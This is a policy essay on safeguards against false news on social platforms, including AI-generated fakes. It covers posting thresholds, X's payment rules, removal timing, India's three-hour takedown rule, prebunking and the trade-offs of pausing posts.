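Safeguards start later with the higher threshold. A falsehood that would end with 1,400 reposts has about 93% of them still to come at the lower threshold but only 29% at the higher one. For a falsehood that would end with 20,000, 95% are still to come even at the higher threshold. A small team using the higher threshold could therefore prevent much of the spread of the largest cascades but would miss most of the spread of ordinary ones.

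Five minutes may be far too short for a new claim, however, because published evidence can take hours to find. Moderators would then have to decide whether to hold or release a post without knowing if it is true.

### Withholding payment

X has begun to use payment rules against some AI-generated falsehoods. Since 3 March 2026, creators lose payments for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI, and permanently if they do it again. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) reports that they can still post the videos. The rule doesn't cover AI-generated images, other subjects or people X doesn't pay.

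In September 2026, X replaced its revenue-sharing programme with one that pays for "original" content. Pavithran reports in *New rules revealed* that the old programme had led some creators to reuse other people's material for money. Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, a post earns nothing if it contains misleading content or has a helpful Community Note. Payouts depend on how many paying subscribers see a post in their main feed.

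That schedule removes the usual time pressure. A note that appears 18 hours after a post is too late to prevent most of its reposts but early enough to stop most of the payment. A platform could delay payouts further to allow more checking without any loss to readers.

Withholding payment from posts with displayed notes has a limited effect because most false posts never get one. In the earlier illustration, a fake that costs ten cents to make breaks even at 10,000 views. If X withholds payment from 15% of such posts, roughly the share of flagged posts that get a displayed note, the break-even point rises only to about 11,800 views. The effect would be larger if notes mostly appeared on the highest-earning posts, or if X suspended authors as well.

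The originality rule could also encourage AI-generated fakes over miscaptioned ones. X excludes copied material, so someone who downloads an old flood photograph and posts it as new can't earn money from it, but a newly generated picture isn't an obvious copy. X does exclude content "created or posted using automated means", but it's unclear under X's rules whether that covers a picture someone made with a generator.

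### Correcting and removing it

Public correction notes appear only once there is evidence, so they rarely slow true posts, but they usually come too late to prevent more than 10% to 20% of a post's reposts. Removing a post stops all further spread, but in practice removal hasn't prevented much more than notes have.

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) estimated how much engagement Facebook prevented by removing posts around the time of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Posts had already received more than three quarters of their expected engagement when Facebook removed them. The removals prevented an estimated 20.5% of the engagement with 3,782 ordinary posts and 22.0% with 61 viral ones.

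Those 61 posts were fewer than 2% of the removals but accounted for about 44% of the prevented engagement. Facebook also took 1.2 times as long to remove them. If it had acted early enough to prevent half of their engagement, it would have prevented about 566,000 more reactions, comments and shares, nearly as many as all the other removals prevented. This is good evidence for checking the fastest-growing posts first, although the study covers everything Facebook removed, not only false news.

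India has tried to solve the problem by giving platforms a deadline. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains that platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours after a competent authority or a court flags it. The three hours don't include the time before an official notices the post.

The simple half-life model, with a half-life of 6.25 hours, shows how much that matters. The California row refers to a law that would have required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025.

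| Deadline | Time after posting | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|
| EU deepfake label, first exposure | 0 hours | 100% |
| India, order arrives immediately | 3 hours | 72% |
| India, order arrives after 12 hours | 15 hours | 19% |
| India, order arrives after 24 hours | 27 hours | 5% |
| California, report arrives immediately | 72 hours | Almost none |

India's deadline can prevent most of a post's spread only if officials act almost at once, and it leaves platforms little time to question an order. Hairsine (2026), in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, reports that around a billion people in India are online, so a mistaken order could hide a true post from a very large audience.

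### Preparing readers in advance

Warnings given before people see a falsehood don't have to catch up with it as it spreads. Some teach readers to recognise common tricks, such as emotional language or false choices, so nobody needs to predict the next false claim. *Countering Misinformation* calls this training "boosting" and considers it unlikely to raise serious ethical problems, because people are free to ignore it.

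Short videos that teach people to recognise manipulation techniques have modest measured benefits. In a YouTube trial that the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published in 2022, more than 22,000 users answered a question about these techniques. Those who had seen a video about a technique were about five percentage points more likely to recognise it when asked within a day. The trial didn't measure whether they shared fewer falsehoods.

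Even a small drop in sharing could matter if every user saw the warning. A 5% fall in R cuts later reposts by about 10% when R is 0.5 and 34% when R is 0.9. But if only a fifth of users see the warning, R falls by 1%, and later reposts fall by about 2% and 9% respectively. These estimates also assume that better recognition leads to less sharing, but in the experiments on AI labels, belief and sharing often changed by different amounts.

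Warnings can make people doubt accurate news too. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Belief in false claims fell, but scepticism rose (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*).

Because most news is true, a little extra scepticism can do more harm than good. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 items a person sees are false. If a warning makes them reject an extra 10% of the false items and an extra 1% of the true ones, they reject two more false items and about ten more true ones.

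Readers may also want help judging a particular post. Full Fact reports a March 2026 poll in which only 3% of British adults found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. Chatbots can help only partly. In the Brennan Center's tests between February and August 2026, they consistently rejected well-known false claims about elections, but Ahmed reports that most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves.

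### What should trigger action?

Safeguards can respond to a post's AI origin, its falsity or its rapid spread. People who favour acting on origin argue that it is a fact about the file, so a platform can act at upload and apply a label without ruling on a political dispute. But this approach misses miscaptioned media and affects a great deal of harmless AI content.

Falsity is the closest of the three to the actual harm. Safeguards based on it treat an old photograph and a generated picture alike if both support the same lie, and they leave honest AI illustrations alone. However, they require someone to decide what is true, and evidence, which often arrives after most of the spread. The Brennan Center's results suggest that software may check familiar claims well, such as stories about rigged voting machines, but an event invented in the past hour is much harder to check.

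Rapid spread is visible immediately and requires no judgment about content. It draws attention to the few posts that account for most of the audience. But true news also spreads quickly, and the shape of a cascade doesn't show whether the news is true.

The three triggers justify different actions. Rapid spread is a sensible reason to check a post or briefly stop recommending it, but a poor one for removing it. AI origin justifies a label, and it helps fact-checkers when a claim depends on whether a picture is authentic. A platform should have evidence that a claim is false before it removes a post, corrects it or withholds payment on the grounds of misinformation. People would still disagree, mainly about what a platform may do in the hours before it has that evidence.

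### The case against early limits

The main objection to slowing posts early is that most of the affected posts could be true. Suppose a platform pauses 20 posts for an hour when each reaches 100 reposts. One is false, and each would otherwise have reached 1,400. Stopping the false post prevents 1,300 reposts. If the pause reduces each true post's later reposts by 10% because people lose interest, the other 19 lose 2,470 reposts in total, nearly twice the number of false reposts prevented.

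Those lost reposts could include a flood warning or a witness's video of police violence, where an hour's delay matters. A defender could reply that one falsehood may do more harm than delaying two true posts, which is plausible for a fake evacuation order but not for a fake sea monster. Platforms could also reduce the harm by limiting only recommendations, so that an author's followers can still see and share the post.

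Another worry is that a government able to demand a pause during a crisis could use it to delay embarrassing news. An hour may be enough to get past a vote or a protest, and users might never know. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (2025) notes that measures such as downranking are hard for users to notice, unlike removal. An author who sees only a low view count won't know there is a decision to appeal.

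Clear rules set in advance are the best safeguard against selective use of pauses. Full Fact, for example, wants platforms to make reliable information more prominent during elections and crises, with clear criteria and transparent thresholds for when to start. Platforms could apply the same principle to pauses by publishing the threshold, notifying the author, ending each pause automatically and letting researchers inspect the records. These rules wouldn't stop a government that controls the platform, but they would make selective use easier to detect.

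People can exploit a public threshold. A group with a few hundred automated accounts could push a rival's true post over the limit to get it paused, or keep its own false posts just below the limit. Counting only reposts from long-established accounts would make this more expensive, but it would delay the response to falsehoods that spread among new users.

### Which safeguards suit volume, and which suit reach?

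If AI mainly adds to the number of falsehoods, the most useful safeguards are those that don't need a person to examine each one. If AI-generated falsehoods became ten times as common, there would be about 166 false posts for every 100 today, and fact-checkers, note raters and moderators would have about 66% more work. Refusals by AI models, bans on accounts that mass-produce fakes, and payment rules could reduce the number of false posts that reach them. Reusing an existing correction on every copy of a picture would also help.

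If AI mainly makes each falsehood travel further, it makes more sense to limit rapid spread. Such limits automatically apply more often to AI-generated posts if those posts do spread further. Having AI models refuse requests would achieve little, because someone who was refused could post an old photograph that spreads almost as far.

In Drolsbach and Pröllochs' data on flagged posts on X from 2023 to January 2025, AI-generated posts accounted for about 8% of all reposts. If refusals had stopped every one of those posts and nothing had taken their place, reposts of false news would have fallen by about 8%, or by about 1% if an ordinary falsehood had replaced each one.

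In the branching model, a safeguard on all false news could match even the 8% by making people share false posts only 4% less if R is 0.5, or 1% less if R is 0.9. For that period, modest friction on all sharing therefore looks more valuable than a perfect block on AI-generated falsehoods, provided people accept the inconvenience when sharing true posts too.

That comparison depends on AI's share of false news staying small. If AI-generated falsehoods became ten times as common and kept their current average reach, they would account for nearly half of all reposts of false news. Preventing them at the source would then do much more to reduce the spread of false news, unless people replaced them with old photographs.
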